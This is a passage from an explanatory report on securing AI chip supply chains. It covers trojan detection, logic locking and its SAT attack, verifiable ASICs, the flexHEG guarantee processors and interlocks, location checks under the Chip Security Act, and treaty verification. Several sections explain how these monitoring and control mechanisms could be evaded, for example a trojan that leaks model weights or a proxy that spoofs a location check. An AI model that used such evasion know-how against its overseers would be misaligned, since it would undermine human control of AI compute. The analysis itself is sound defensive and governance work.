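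Inspecting more samples can make up for random misses, such as when dust covers the altered cell on one chip but not on another. But no number of samples will help if the method can't detect the trojan at all, for example because a saboteur has exchanged two cells that look identical under the microscope. If the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the method can detect the kind of trojan a foundry would use, the overall chance of finding it can't exceed 50%, whatever the sample size.

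The formulas also assume that the supplier has no influence over the sample. A supplier that chooses all 300 chips can send clean ones, which reduces the chance of detection to zero. If it chooses half of them, only the other 150 can reveal sabotage, and with f = 1% the chance of detection falls to 78%. A supplier that doesn't choose any chips but learns in advance which serial numbers the buyer will inspect can also make sure that those chips are clean.

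The buyer can prevent this by taking delivery of the whole shipment before picking a random sample. The buyer's own staff should take the sample to the laboratory, since a carrier could swap the chips on the way. A foundry that has altered 1% of the chips would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection by luck. To be confident of escaping, it would need help from whoever picks the sample, carries it or writes the laboratory's report.

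## Designs that do not depend on one honest factory

Inspection can catch a dishonest foundry only after it has made the chips, and only if somebody examines the right ones. Designers can instead arrange the work so that one dishonest factory can't compromise the system alone. They can hide the chip's purpose from the factory, check the chip's outputs while it runs, or share a task among chips from different makers. Each method changes which parties could together break some security properties, but it may leave other properties unprotected or even make them easier to break.

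### Hiding the design from the foundry

A foundry builds a chip from the bottom up, starting with the transistors and finishing with the coarser wiring on top. In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a second factory that the designer trusts adds the rest. According to *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), the upper layers are cheap enough to make in-house. The advanced foundry sees the logic cells but only some of the connections between them, so a saboteur there has trouble finding a target such as the privilege check or random number generator.

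For a trojan aimed at a particular circuit, the breaking coalition should change from {foundry} to {advanced foundry, second factory}. But design tools tend to place connected cells close together, which gives the foundry clues about the missing wires. Sisejkovic and colleagues report that the method's security is still under debate, and *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) notes that the capacitor-based trojan from *A2* evaded it. Splitting also makes availability worse. Either factory can ruin the chips without understanding them, so the second factory alone is a new breaking coalition, {second factory}.

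Logic locking hides the design by leaving it incomplete. The designer adds gates that each depend on one bit of a secret key. For example, a gate might pass a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and invert it if the bit is 1. The foundry makes and tests the chip without the key, and the designer loads the key afterwards. With a wrong key, the chip gives wrong outputs. The German company Hensoldt Cyber has used this method to produce a processor that Sisejkovic and colleagues describe as the first fully locked commercial one.

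In 2015, researchers published an attack that defeated every earlier locking scheme. It uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The attacker needs the locked design, which the foundry has, and a working chip, which anyone can buy if the product is sold publicly. The solver finds an input for which some of the possible keys would produce different outputs. The attacker runs that input on the working chip, rules out every key that would give a different output from the chip's, and repeats the process until all the remaining keys behave identically. If each input ruled out half the keys, the attacker would need 128 inputs to find a 128-bit key, whereas guessing could take 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

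Designers responded with locks in which each wrong key causes errors on very few inputs, so that each question rules out few keys. But a chip with the wrong key then works almost correctly, and the added circuits are distinctive enough for an attacker to find and remove. From about 2018, researchers also used machine learning to break locks and to design better ones. By January 2023, attackers had broken roughly 70% to 75% of the published schemes that Sisejkovic and colleagues reviewed (their text and chart give different figures), and many of the rest had not been fully tested. Their study appeared on the letterhead of Hensoldt Cyber, which has a commercial reason to speak well of locking, so the poor record they report is more believable.

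The foundry may be able to get around the lock by adding a simple trojan that leaks the key after the designer has loaded it. It can do this without knowing what the rest of the chip does. Other attackers have read keys from finished chips by probing them. The lock is meant to make sabotage require both the foundry and the key holder, but these attacks can let the foundry act alone.

Someone must also store the keys. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a subsystem called CITADEL that manages locking and gives each chip an identity that a foundry can't copy. A cloud service stores the keys and identities. Whoever runs that service, or breaks into it, could unlock the protected designs, so the defence requires trusting a party that an ordinary chip doesn't need.

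Even a perfect lock would not show that the chip is correct. Locking makes it harder for a foundry to choose a target, but some sabotage needs no target. A foundry can add a counter that eventually stops the clock, or make transistors that wear out early. The chip would still accept its key and work normally at first. Locking does not provide what Bellemare calls "proof of fabrication", a way for outsiders to verify that a physical chip matches its published design. Secrecy makes this verification harder, because outsiders can't compare a chip with a design they are not allowed to see.

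### Chips that the user completes

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic the user sets after fabrication, by loading a file that configures and connects its general-purpose blocks. The foundry can't know in advance which blocks will handle a secret or make an important decision. Petrie and Aarne add that an FPGA's regular structure may make physical irregularities easier to spot, and that the user can switch between configurations that do the same job in different ways. A trojan in one block would therefore often miss the logic it was meant to attack. It would be more effective in the fixed circuits that load the configuration, because every user needs them and the foundry knows where they are.

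The same flexibility lets an attacker replace the logic by loading another file. Manufacturers therefore offer FPGAs that accept only files encrypted or signed with a particular key. *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware* (Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues, 2019) argues that this merely concentrates the risk in the company that holds the key, since a thief could steal the key and a government could demand it.

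Coughlin and colleagues generate the key inside the FPGA. A provisioning program running on the device creates a key pair, signs the first configuration with the secret key, and stores that key where only the FPGA can reach it. It then sets secure boot to reject anything without the right signature. Any later update must satisfy a policy built into the current configuration, which might require the user's approval as well as the developer's. A developer who wants no updates at all can have the FPGA discard the secret key. They built the system on a commercial Xilinx FPGA.

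This removes {key holder} as a breaking coalition. {FPGA manufacturer} remains, because the design relies on the manufacturer being honest while it makes and provisions the device. The design protects the user if the manufacturer later becomes dishonest or is forced by a government to cooperate. FPGAs are also much slower than chips built for a single job, so they suit a root of trust or another small security component better than the accelerator itself.

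### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Some owners have access to a trustworthy factory that is many years out of date. It could make a chip for the whole task, but the chip would be slow and use a lot of power. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes Zebra, a system that divides the task between two ASICs, which are chips designed for one application. The prover, a fast chip from an untrustworthy foundry, does the calculation and produces a proof that the result is right. The verifier, a slow chip from the trustworthy factory, checks the proof.

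The calculation must first be written as layers of additions and multiplications, in which each layer uses only the results of the one before. The protocol then runs roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends the input, and the prover returns what it claims is the output.
2. The verifier uses random numbers to condense the claimed output into a single value.
3. The prover answers a series of random questions, which turn the claim about the final layer into a claim about the layer before it.
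4. The two chips repeat this, layer by layer, until the claim concerns the original input. The verifier has that input and can check the claim itself.

A prover that lies about the output must keep its answers consistent without knowing what the next question will be. The chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output is less than:

ε = (⌈log₂ Y⌉ + 5d × log₂ G) ÷ F

where Y is the number of output values, d the number of layers, G the number of operations in each layer, and F the size of the number system. Zebra works with whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which is F. With 20 layers, 16,384 operations per layer, 16,384 outputs and a prime near 2⁶¹, ε is 1,414 ÷ (2.3 × 10¹⁸), or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. This limit holds however much computing power the prover has.

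Checking takes less work than calculating because the verifier's effort for each layer grows only with the logarithm of the layer's size. Ignoring constant factors, the calculation in this example takes d × G steps, or about 330,000. Checking it takes d × log₂ G steps plus one for each input and output value, or about 33,000 in total.

The advanced foundry no longer has to be trusted for correctness, because a wrong answer from its chip will almost certainly fail the check. The verifier's maker must still be trusted and could break correctness alone, since its chip determines whether each result is accepted. Confidentiality is less secure because the prover sees the input. Wahby and colleagues therefore require that the prover be isolated from everything except the verifier, but they acknowledge that they have not solved the separate problem of blocking hidden channels, such as electromagnetic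 signals. Either chip can still stop the machine, so two manufacturers, instead of one, could each break availability alone.

### What the proofs cost

In earlier proof systems, the prover did at least 100,000 times as much work as the calculation required, and usually more than 10 million times as much. Zebra can tolerate a large overhead because advanced factories are so much better than old ones. Wahby and colleagues give the example of India, whose factories were then 25 years behind. Measured by chip area multiplied by energy, their technology was about 100 million times worse than the best available.

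Zebra beat a single trustworthy chip only when the two factories' technology was more than a decade apart and the calculation had tens of thousands of suitable operations. It was two to three times better for large number-theoretic transforms, which are common in cryptography, and about twice as good for several hundred elliptic-curve calculations running in parallel. These comparisons left out the work of preparing the data that the verifier uses for its questions. Under the design, a trustworthy source would regularly send the owner this data on hard drives.

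*Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, calls this arrangement "preposterous" and presents Giraffe, a system that counts the preparation in its overhead. Giraffe breaks even when it runs about 30 copies of the same calculation on different inputs, and it can handle calculations 500 times as large as Zebra could. But it still needs a wide technology gap between the two factories, and the researchers say the absolute overhead of checking remains very high.

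AI models seem well suited to these proofs because most of their work consists of multiplications and additions that run in parallel. But the proofs use exact whole numbers, while models usually calculate with rounded fractions. Many models also contain steps that compare numbers, such as replacing negative values with zero, and comparisons take many additions and multiplications to express. The verifier's work grows with the size of the input, and a model's weights count as input unless the designer fixes them in advance. The two papers' main examples were transforms, cryptography and image matching, which are far smaller tasks than running a large language model. Their figures are about a decade old, so they show why the idea was impractical for AI then but don't measure what a proof would require today.

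### An interlock around an untrusted accelerator

When proving every result is impractical, an owner can still monitor what the accelerator receives and sends. In the flexHEG proposal, the guarantee processor does this monitoring. It is a chip small and simple enough for outsiders to audit. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it access to an interlock, a component placed on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the accelerator. The guarantee processor's designers then need to know little about how the accelerator works. An enclosure has to stop attackers from connecting a wire around the interlock.

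The location of the interlock determines whose sabotage it can expose. A technician would find an interlock on the accelerator die very hard to bypass, but the foundry that makes the die can corrupt both the interlock and the accelerator. Putting the interlock on a separate chip from another foundry avoids that problem. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place because owners can replace it in existing machines, and Amazon already fits its own cards in NVL72 racks. But the accelerators in such a rack also exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card, so an interlock there would miss much of the traffic.

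With a well-placed interlock, the owner can establish which programs and data entered the accelerator, how much data left it, and which other accelerators received that data. The interlock can also encrypt everything that leaves so that only approved machines can read it. An outsider could not then read weights sent by a trojan. To steal the weights over the network, the foundry would need help from someone who controls an approved machine, so the set of parties needed for the theft would grow from {foundry} to {foundry, recipient}. The trojan could still leak small amounts of data, for example by varying the timing of its messages or the chip's power use.

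The interlock adds risks. It handles the data before encryption, so its maker could leak the weights or block the accelerator. In the design that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each interlock shares one encryption key with all its recipients, so an attacker who compromised one recipient could read the interlock's messages to the others or forge new ones.

One proposed use of interlocks is to count how many operations contributed to a model. Each interlock keeps a running total for each accelerator and attaches the list of totals to any data it sends. The receiving interlock keeps the higher total for each accelerator. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The list gives the correct total of 3,000, whereas a single counter might add the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000. But each accelerator's total must come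 from its internal counters, its instructions or an estimate based on its power use. A dishonest accelerator could falsify its counters or do work nobody requested.

The interlock also can't tell whether the accelerator's answers are right. It may record that the correct weights and instructions went in, but a wrong number coming out looks much like a right one. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor recalculate a random part of each result. They would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, which would let it recheck about 1/192 of the accelerator's work. The chance of catching at least one of n wrong results would be:

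1 − (191/192)ⁿ

A multiplier that wears out early makes constant errors, and the guarantee processor would have a 95% chance of detecting the fault after about 575 wrong results. A trojan that alters one result when a rare trigger occurs would escape detection 99.5% of the time. Even after 100 such attacks, the processor would have only a 41% chance of catching at least one. The processor must also allow for harmless differences, because adding rounded numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. A saboteur could hide small errors within that allowance.

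### Three chips from three makers

A saboteur might target the guarantee processor itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying three from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and following the majority. Suppose that each has a probability p of being compromised, independently of the others. In the worst case, any two compromised chips cooperate to give the same wrong answer. The majority is then wrong if exactly two chips are compromised or if all three are:

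3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 5%, the result is 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk with a single chip. The true risk may be lower, because two chips compromised by different attackers might give different wrong answers.

But if each chip handles a secret, a single compromised chip can leak it. The chance that at least one of the three is compromised is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, nearly three times the risk with one chip. If the machine stops whenever the chips disagree, there is also a 14% chance that a compromised chip could stop it. An owner might accept that risk because a wrong answer would then get through only if all three chips were compromised, which has a probability of 0.0125%.

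| Arrangement | Property | Breaking coalitions | Risk if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip, A | Any | {A} | 5% |
| Three chips, and the majority decides | Correctness | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | 0.7% |
| Three chips, and each sees the secret | Confidentiality | {A}, {B}, {C} | 14% |
| Three chips, and any disagreement stops the machine | Correctness | {A, B, C} | 0.0125% |
| Three chips, and any disagreement stops the machine | Availability | {A}, {B}, {C} | 14% |

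These figures hold only if the vote counter is not compromised. If it is another chip with a 5% chance of being compromised, the risk to correctness is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.00725), or about 5.7%, which is worse than the 5% risk of using one chip without a vote. Voting helps only if the vote counter is much more trustworthy than the chips, for example because it is simple enough to inspect thoroughly.

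### Splitting a secret

Diversity can protect confidentiality if no chip ever holds the whole secret. Mavroudis and colleagues designed a system called Myst for keys used in decryption and signing. In a group of three chips, each chooses a random number, and the secret key x is the sum of the three:

x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

The chips never put these shares together. Each chip uses its share to calculate and publish a value that doesn't reveal the share, and the published values combine into the public key. Before publishing, every chip must commit to its value by sending the others a hash of it. Otherwise, a dishonest chip could wait for the others' values and then choose its own to control the result. To decrypt or sign, each chip does part of the calculation with its own share.

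An attacker who wants the key must compromise every chip. If each of k chips is independently compromised with probability p, the risk is pᵏ, so three chips at 5% give a risk of 0.0125%. The electronics that connect the chips need not be trusted, because the chips sign their messages and encrypt any secret ones. The owner still has to trust the people who write the chips' software and the operator who selects the chips. Availability gets worse, because one chip that does not take part stops the whole group. Other schemes let any two of three chips use the key, which would put the risks to confidentiality and availability at about 0.7% each, provided the uncompromised chips can recognise a false contribution.

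Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 tamper-resistant chips and reported less than 1% computational overhead for decryption and signing. Similar methods can work inside a single chip package. *AuthenTree* (2025) describes how several chiplets, the small dies that make up some processors, can jointly authenticate the rest. The circuits add as little as 0.48% to the chip's area. Authentication can detect a forged chiplet, but a genuine one might still contain a trojan inserted at its foundry.

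An AI developer could use Myst's approach for the key that signs accelerator firmware or the key that decrypts stored weights. The approach doesn't extend easily to running the model. Methods exist for computing on split data, but Bellemare notes that their poor performance is one reason developers turn to trusted execution environments. In an ordinary accelerator, the weights must be readable while the chip uses them, and the chip's maker can expose them without anyone else's help.

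Voting with accelerators is also expensive, because three doing the same work cost three times as much as one. Three small guarantee processors are far more affordable. Different brands of accelerator may also round numbers differently, so even untampered chips would not always produce identical results.

### Whether three makers are really independent

All these calculations assume that one maker's dishonesty makes another's no more likely. Mavroudis and colleagues ask for chips whose supply chains never cross, which is a demanding condition. Suppose three makers share a supplier that can corrupt all their chips in the same way, and that this supplier has a probability q of being compromised. The risk that the majority is wrong becomes:

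q + (1 − q)(3p² − 2p³)

If q is just 1%, the risk rises from 0.7% to 1.7%. For a key split among the three chips, the risk rises from 0.0125% to about 1%, which is about 80 times as high. Adding a fourth or fifth maker would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared supplier.

Companies typically lay out their chips with software from Cadence or Synopsys, according to Sisejkovic and colleagues, so at least two of any three makers may well share a vendor. A corrupted tool would still have to identify what to alter in several different designs, which makes a coordinated attack difficult. A licensed circuit block is an easier target because it is nearly the same in every chip that includes it. For example, chips from rival companies could use the open block Caliptra as their root of trust, and any mistake that outside reviewers missed would then affect all of those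 companies.

A shared foundry is a more serious link between chips, since it has their complete layouts and makes the last changes. In 2016, Wahby and colleagues counted 13 top-end foundries in five countries and expected only four to be able to make chips at 14 nm or below. They warned that with so few foundries, two might well collude, and comparing their chips would then fail to reveal sabotage. Three brands of accelerator may even come from the same foundry, in which case voting among them would give no protection against that foundry.

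There are also few memory suppliers, and Samsung both sells memory to NVIDIA and fabricates chips for it. A buyer who chose one accelerator for its foundry and another for its memory could end up relying on the same company for both. SK Hynix also supplies memory to NVIDIA, but it is South Korean, like Samsung, so one government might be able to compel both companies.

Independence is easier to achieve for small security chips, which don't need the newest manufacturing process. An owner could order three guarantee processors from older foundries in different countries, have separate teams design them with different tools, and avoid shared licensed blocks. One of the three might even be a processor made before trojans were a concern, an option also discussed in arms control.

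## Hardware that rival states must both trust

Buying from makers in different countries helps only if governments don't interfere with the products, and some governments do. A state can secretly own a supplier or force one to cooperate. An agreement to limit AI development would make the problem harder, because each state would have to rely on hardware that its rival might have helped build.

### A vendor owned by two intelligence services

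The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post, working with the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF, reported that the American CIA and West Germany's BND had secretly bought the company in 1970. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018. The agencies had the company sell many customers machines with weakened encryption, which let American and German codebreakers read their messages.

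The evidence is much stronger than for the alleged Supermicro implants. The journalists had internal histories written by the two agencies. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry also reported in November 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993.

Inspection would not have helped a customer who had only the machines and the manufacturer's documents. The machines encrypted and decrypted messages as the manual described, and each matched others of the same model because the weakness was in the design. Most employees didn't know about the weakness. The owners were a breaking coalition for confidentiality. Customers had no reason to suspect them because Crypto AG appeared to be an independent company in a neutral country. The Soviet Union and China never bought its machines. States looking for a neutral company to build treaty equipment would have to check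 who owns the company as well as where it is based.

### Trusted foundries and domestic chips

The US Defense Department tried to solve the problem by approving factories. Its Trusted Foundry programme began in 2004 with an IBM contract, and a defence agency accredited other suppliers whose staff and buildings met its security rules. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment fund. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes in 2018, so the programme could not supply the newest chips.

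The department has since relied more on commercial factories and on technical evidence that their chips are unaltered. It has also paid for advanced domestic production, and in 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make defence chips under the Secure Enclave programme. Accreditation doesn't change a foundry's ability to sabotage chips, but technical evidence can reduce it to the extent that inspection can detect alterations.

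China has mainly restricted purchases of foreign chips. In May 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the American memory maker Micron. The regulator cited serious security risks but published no technical details. Guidelines issued later that year steered government agencies away from Intel and AMD processors.

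Each country replaces foreign suppliers with domestic ones, over which it has more legal control. This may protect its own machines, but it can't reassure a rival. The Pentagon's approval of a factory gives Chinese officials no more reason to trust the chips made there, and the same is true for American officials when Beijing does the approving.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

NVIDIA designed its H20 accelerator for the Chinese market, keeping its performance low enough to comply with US export rules. In July 2025, soon after Washington had agreed to let sales resume, a Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA's executives. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulator was concerned about "tracking and positioning" functions in the chip. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the regulator also accused NVIDIA of building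 in kill switches, which let somebody disable a chip remotely.

The regulator attributed these claims to unnamed American AI experts and presented no test results, code or altered chip. It may have been referring to remarks made that spring by Bill Foster, a US congressman and former physicist. Foster told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in NVIDIA's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster was planning a bill that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting.

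NVIDIA denied the accusation in August. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that NVIDIA chips contain none of the three and never will. Nobody appears to have published evidence against that denial, but a buyer who can't read all of NVIDIA's firmware can't confirm it either.

Foster's statement and NVIDIA's denial can both be true. An accelerator with its own secret key and a network connection has most of what a location check needs, even if no software currently performs one. NVIDIA signs the firmware, so it could add that software later. Even if the H20 contains no kill switch, a Chinese buyer still depends on NVIDIA's future conduct and on what the US government might order the company to do.

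Both sides also had commercial or political reasons for their positions. NVIDIA wanted to keep selling in China, while Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Beijing's concerns did not lead to a lasting ban on NVIDIA's products. The Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, reports that in January 2026 China cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200.

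### What the Chip Security Act would require

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, two months before the dispute. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes it as a response to reports that smugglers were taking restricted chips into China. The original bill required makers, before exporting a chip, to include technology that could verify its location.

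Later versions gave the government more choice. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a revised text for the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips within a year of enactment. This could be an on-site audit, a reliable company's statement that it still has all its chips, a location check over the network, or another method the department considers good enough.

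In a network check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. But a smuggler who has copied the chip's secret key could leave an ordinary computer near the server to answer in the chip's place. The US government would therefore have to trust whoever loaded the key and whoever runs the server.

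A simpler weakness of audits is that chip owners may know when they will happen. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, notes that the version of the bill passed by a House committee calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. An owner who knows the date could lend chips out and get them back in time for the count.

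The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that administering the law would take ten additional full-time employees and cost $12 million up to 2031. Such a small staff suggests that companies would do most of the checking themselves.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence bill with few changes, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was likely to become law but had not yet done so.

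The semiconductor industry's trade association, which includes NVIDIA, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster recalled NVIDIA's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). Foster supports the bill and had nothing in writing, but NVIDIA's later conduct makes his account more believable. On 30 November, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can report where accelerators are running.

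### Disclosed functions and secret ones

NVIDIA discloses Fleet Intelligence, and the customer installs it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the tool estimates location from data about the chip and from network delays, and NVIDIA does not automatically receive the location from every customer. If a secret function were built into firmware, the customer would have no chance to refuse it, limit what it sends or block its connection.

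Disclosing software to customers does not give them control over it, however. In 2025 NVIDIA defended "optional software features, controlled by the user" as quite different from a kill switch. A cloud company that must run Fleet Intelligence to keep doing business with NVIDIA knows about the software but has little choice about using it.

NVIDIA argues that mandatory hardware controls would weaken security and make foreign buyers distrust American technology. Anyone who stole the means to operate a kill switch could disable other people's machines, and the owners could not remove the flaw. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

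NVIDIA's example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993. The government would hold copies of the keys so that it could read messages with legal authority. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could bypass this access while still using the encryption. The main safeguard was a 16-bit checksum, and a user could find a false value that passed it in about 65,000 tries. The case supports NVIDIA's point that such controls can contain mistakes. But it is poor evidence about secret backdoors, because the government's access was public from the start and buyers knew about it when they rejected the chip.

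Supporters of location checks reply that they are asking for much less than a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes exist on NVIDIA's H100 and that chips already send out data about their temperature and power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that checks on how exported chips are used could replace bans on sales to whole countries, which would let American companies sell more.

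The bill's text addresses some of NVIDIA's objections. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier draft that prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's later text is weaker, and says that nothing in the law directs the department to require physical changes to the hardware, a kill switch, or a function that disables chips outside an approved area. A foreign buyer might notice that this wording does not clearly forbid any of them.

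A location check that only reports where a machine is reduces the owner's privacy somewhat but leaves the machine running, so the case against it is weaker than the case against a kill switch. It could still damage trust abroad. Chinese officials were able to accuse NVIDIA partly because American politicians had publicly proposed such controls, and a mandate would make similar accusations easier to believe. The damage would be smaller if buyers could read the code and confirm that the machine runs nothing else.

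### Covert and overt adversaries in a treaty

An agreement between states to limit AI development would need stronger evidence than a chip's location. Each state would want to know what its rival's accelerators compute without revealing its own models. In the flexHEG design, a guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work inside a sealed enclosure and reports only whether that work followed the rules.

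Petrie and Aarne consider four uses of such a device, which differ in who the attacker is. In domestic oversight, a government regulates companies under its own laws and can rely on a cloud provider as an intermediary. When the device protects an AI system from theft, the owner wants it to work. The other two uses, verifying a treaty and enforcing one, are harder. The state under inspection owns the building, employs the technicians and can study as many devices as it likes. It may also have helped design or manufacture them. There may be no outside body that both states would trust with access to their AI programmes.

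Verification checks whether a state has kept the rules so far. Tamper evidence is enough against a covert adversary, which fears getting caught, provided that other states would respond. For example, a government might want to train a larger model than the treaty allows while its rivals keep obeying the limit. It would lose that advantage if it were caught.

Enforcement concerns what a state could do later. An overt adversary may obey for years, then leave the treaty, break open its machines and use them freely. Only an enclosure that disables the accelerator when opened would prevent this, and few governments would want a rival to help make a device that can destroy their computers.

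The same government might be both kinds of adversary, hiding small violations in peacetime and no longer hiding them in a war. A treaty that relies on tamper evidence can warn the other states that the agreement has ended, but it can't stop that government from using the chips.

### Designing a device with a rival

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes several ways for states to obtain a design they can all accept. The table shows what states must still take on trust under each approach.

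| Approach | How it works | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Review an existing design | Experts from all sides examine a commercial or open design | It may contain a weakness that reviewers can't recognise |
| Design a new device together | Each side must justify every choice to the others | It takes time, and the factory could depart from the design |
| Use two processors, one from each bloc | The device locks if their outputs differ | Either bloc can stop the machine |
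| Let each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips | Each maker wants an enclosure that its rival can't open | It does not suit the guarantee processor, which could restrict the rival's chips |

Publishing a design does not reveal every backdoor. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that became a US standard in 2006. The published standard contained fixed numbers whose origin nobody had properly explained. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose those numbers could have kept a related secret and used it to predict the output. Nobody could tell from reading the standard whether such a secret existed. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions about the NSA's role.

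If the rival states had designed the standard together, one of them could have insisted on choosing the numbers by a public procedure that left no room for a secret. Aarne and Petrie think this kind of justification matters most for the enclosure, because physical security is a less mature science than cryptography and engineers can't prove an enclosure secure the way they can prove some software correct.

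Two processors, one from each of two rival blocs, A and B, work like the three chips that stop whenever they disagree. A false report would require A and B to collude, which is unlikely between rivals. Other countries could also rely on the device if they thought such collusion unlikely. But either bloc could stop the other's data centres by making its own processor disagree. The circuit that compares the outputs also needs an enclosure that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

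### Watching the factory and recording the keys

States that agree on a design must still make sure that the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie propose having representatives of each major bloc on site, cameras throughout the building and background checks on staff. An international official would have to authorise any change of design before the manufacturing equipment could produce it. A separate party would test the chips, with each chip assigned to a laboratory at random.

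They would also assign finished devices to customers at random. This prevents a state from having a sabotaged batch made and then buying it for its own data centres. A state that bought 1% of all devices would receive, on average, only 1% of the altered ones. To obtain 1,000 altered devices, it would have to get about 100,000 through the factory's checks.

The parties also need to know which keys belong to genuine devices. A single issuer of certificates could forge reports, so each side can record the public keys at the factory and publish its own table. A report counts only if the key that signed it appears in both tables. Neither side can then invent a device alone, although either can refuse to list a genuine one. The tables don't show whether somebody has copied a device's secret key, so the device should generate that key itself while both sides watch.

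After delivery, inspectors would visit randomly chosen devices to look for signs of tampering. They would need a register of who owns each device and where it is. Each device might also log when it was switched off, because a long period off could have given somebody time to open it. Broken devices would go to a facility that verifiably destroys them, so that nobody could practice tampering on them or use them for spare parts.

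### A data centre secured by both sides

Building trusted hardware into every accelerator would take years and depend on chip makers that some states distrust. Baker and colleagues therefore combine trusted hardware with methods that work around untrusted chips. Their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, proposes six layers of verification.

One layer uses security features inside the accelerators. Another uses devices vetted by both sides to copy the data passing between accelerators. A third uses sensors that measure quantities such as power, to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

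The copied data and sensor readings must be analyzed on a computer that neither side can secretly control. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure. The inspected state might repeat part of a declared training run there and show that it gives the same result. A few machines in one building are far easier to guard and examine than hundreds of thousands of accelerators. If the building has no outside connection and only a short, agreed answer leaves it, a trojan in one of its chips has little opportunity to send the model to a foreign government. The trojan could still falsify the calculation, so the two sides might run the calculation on chips from different makers and compare the results.

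Other reports from 2025 also combine technology with access. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. Harack and colleagues examine several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* and treat the ability to verify compliance as a condition of political success. Scher and Thiergart's approach can start sooner, but a state would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most sensitive buildings. Aarne and Petrie's devices would require fewer visits, but only after a large industrial project.

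Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent". If each of six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. But the network devices and the sensors both seem to need the jointly secured cluster for their analysis. If a state secretly controlled that cluster, both layers would fail, and a violation would have about a 6% chance of escaping the other four. Whistleblowers and interviewed staff may also stay silent for the same reason, such as fear of one government.

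### Old processors in nuclear inspections

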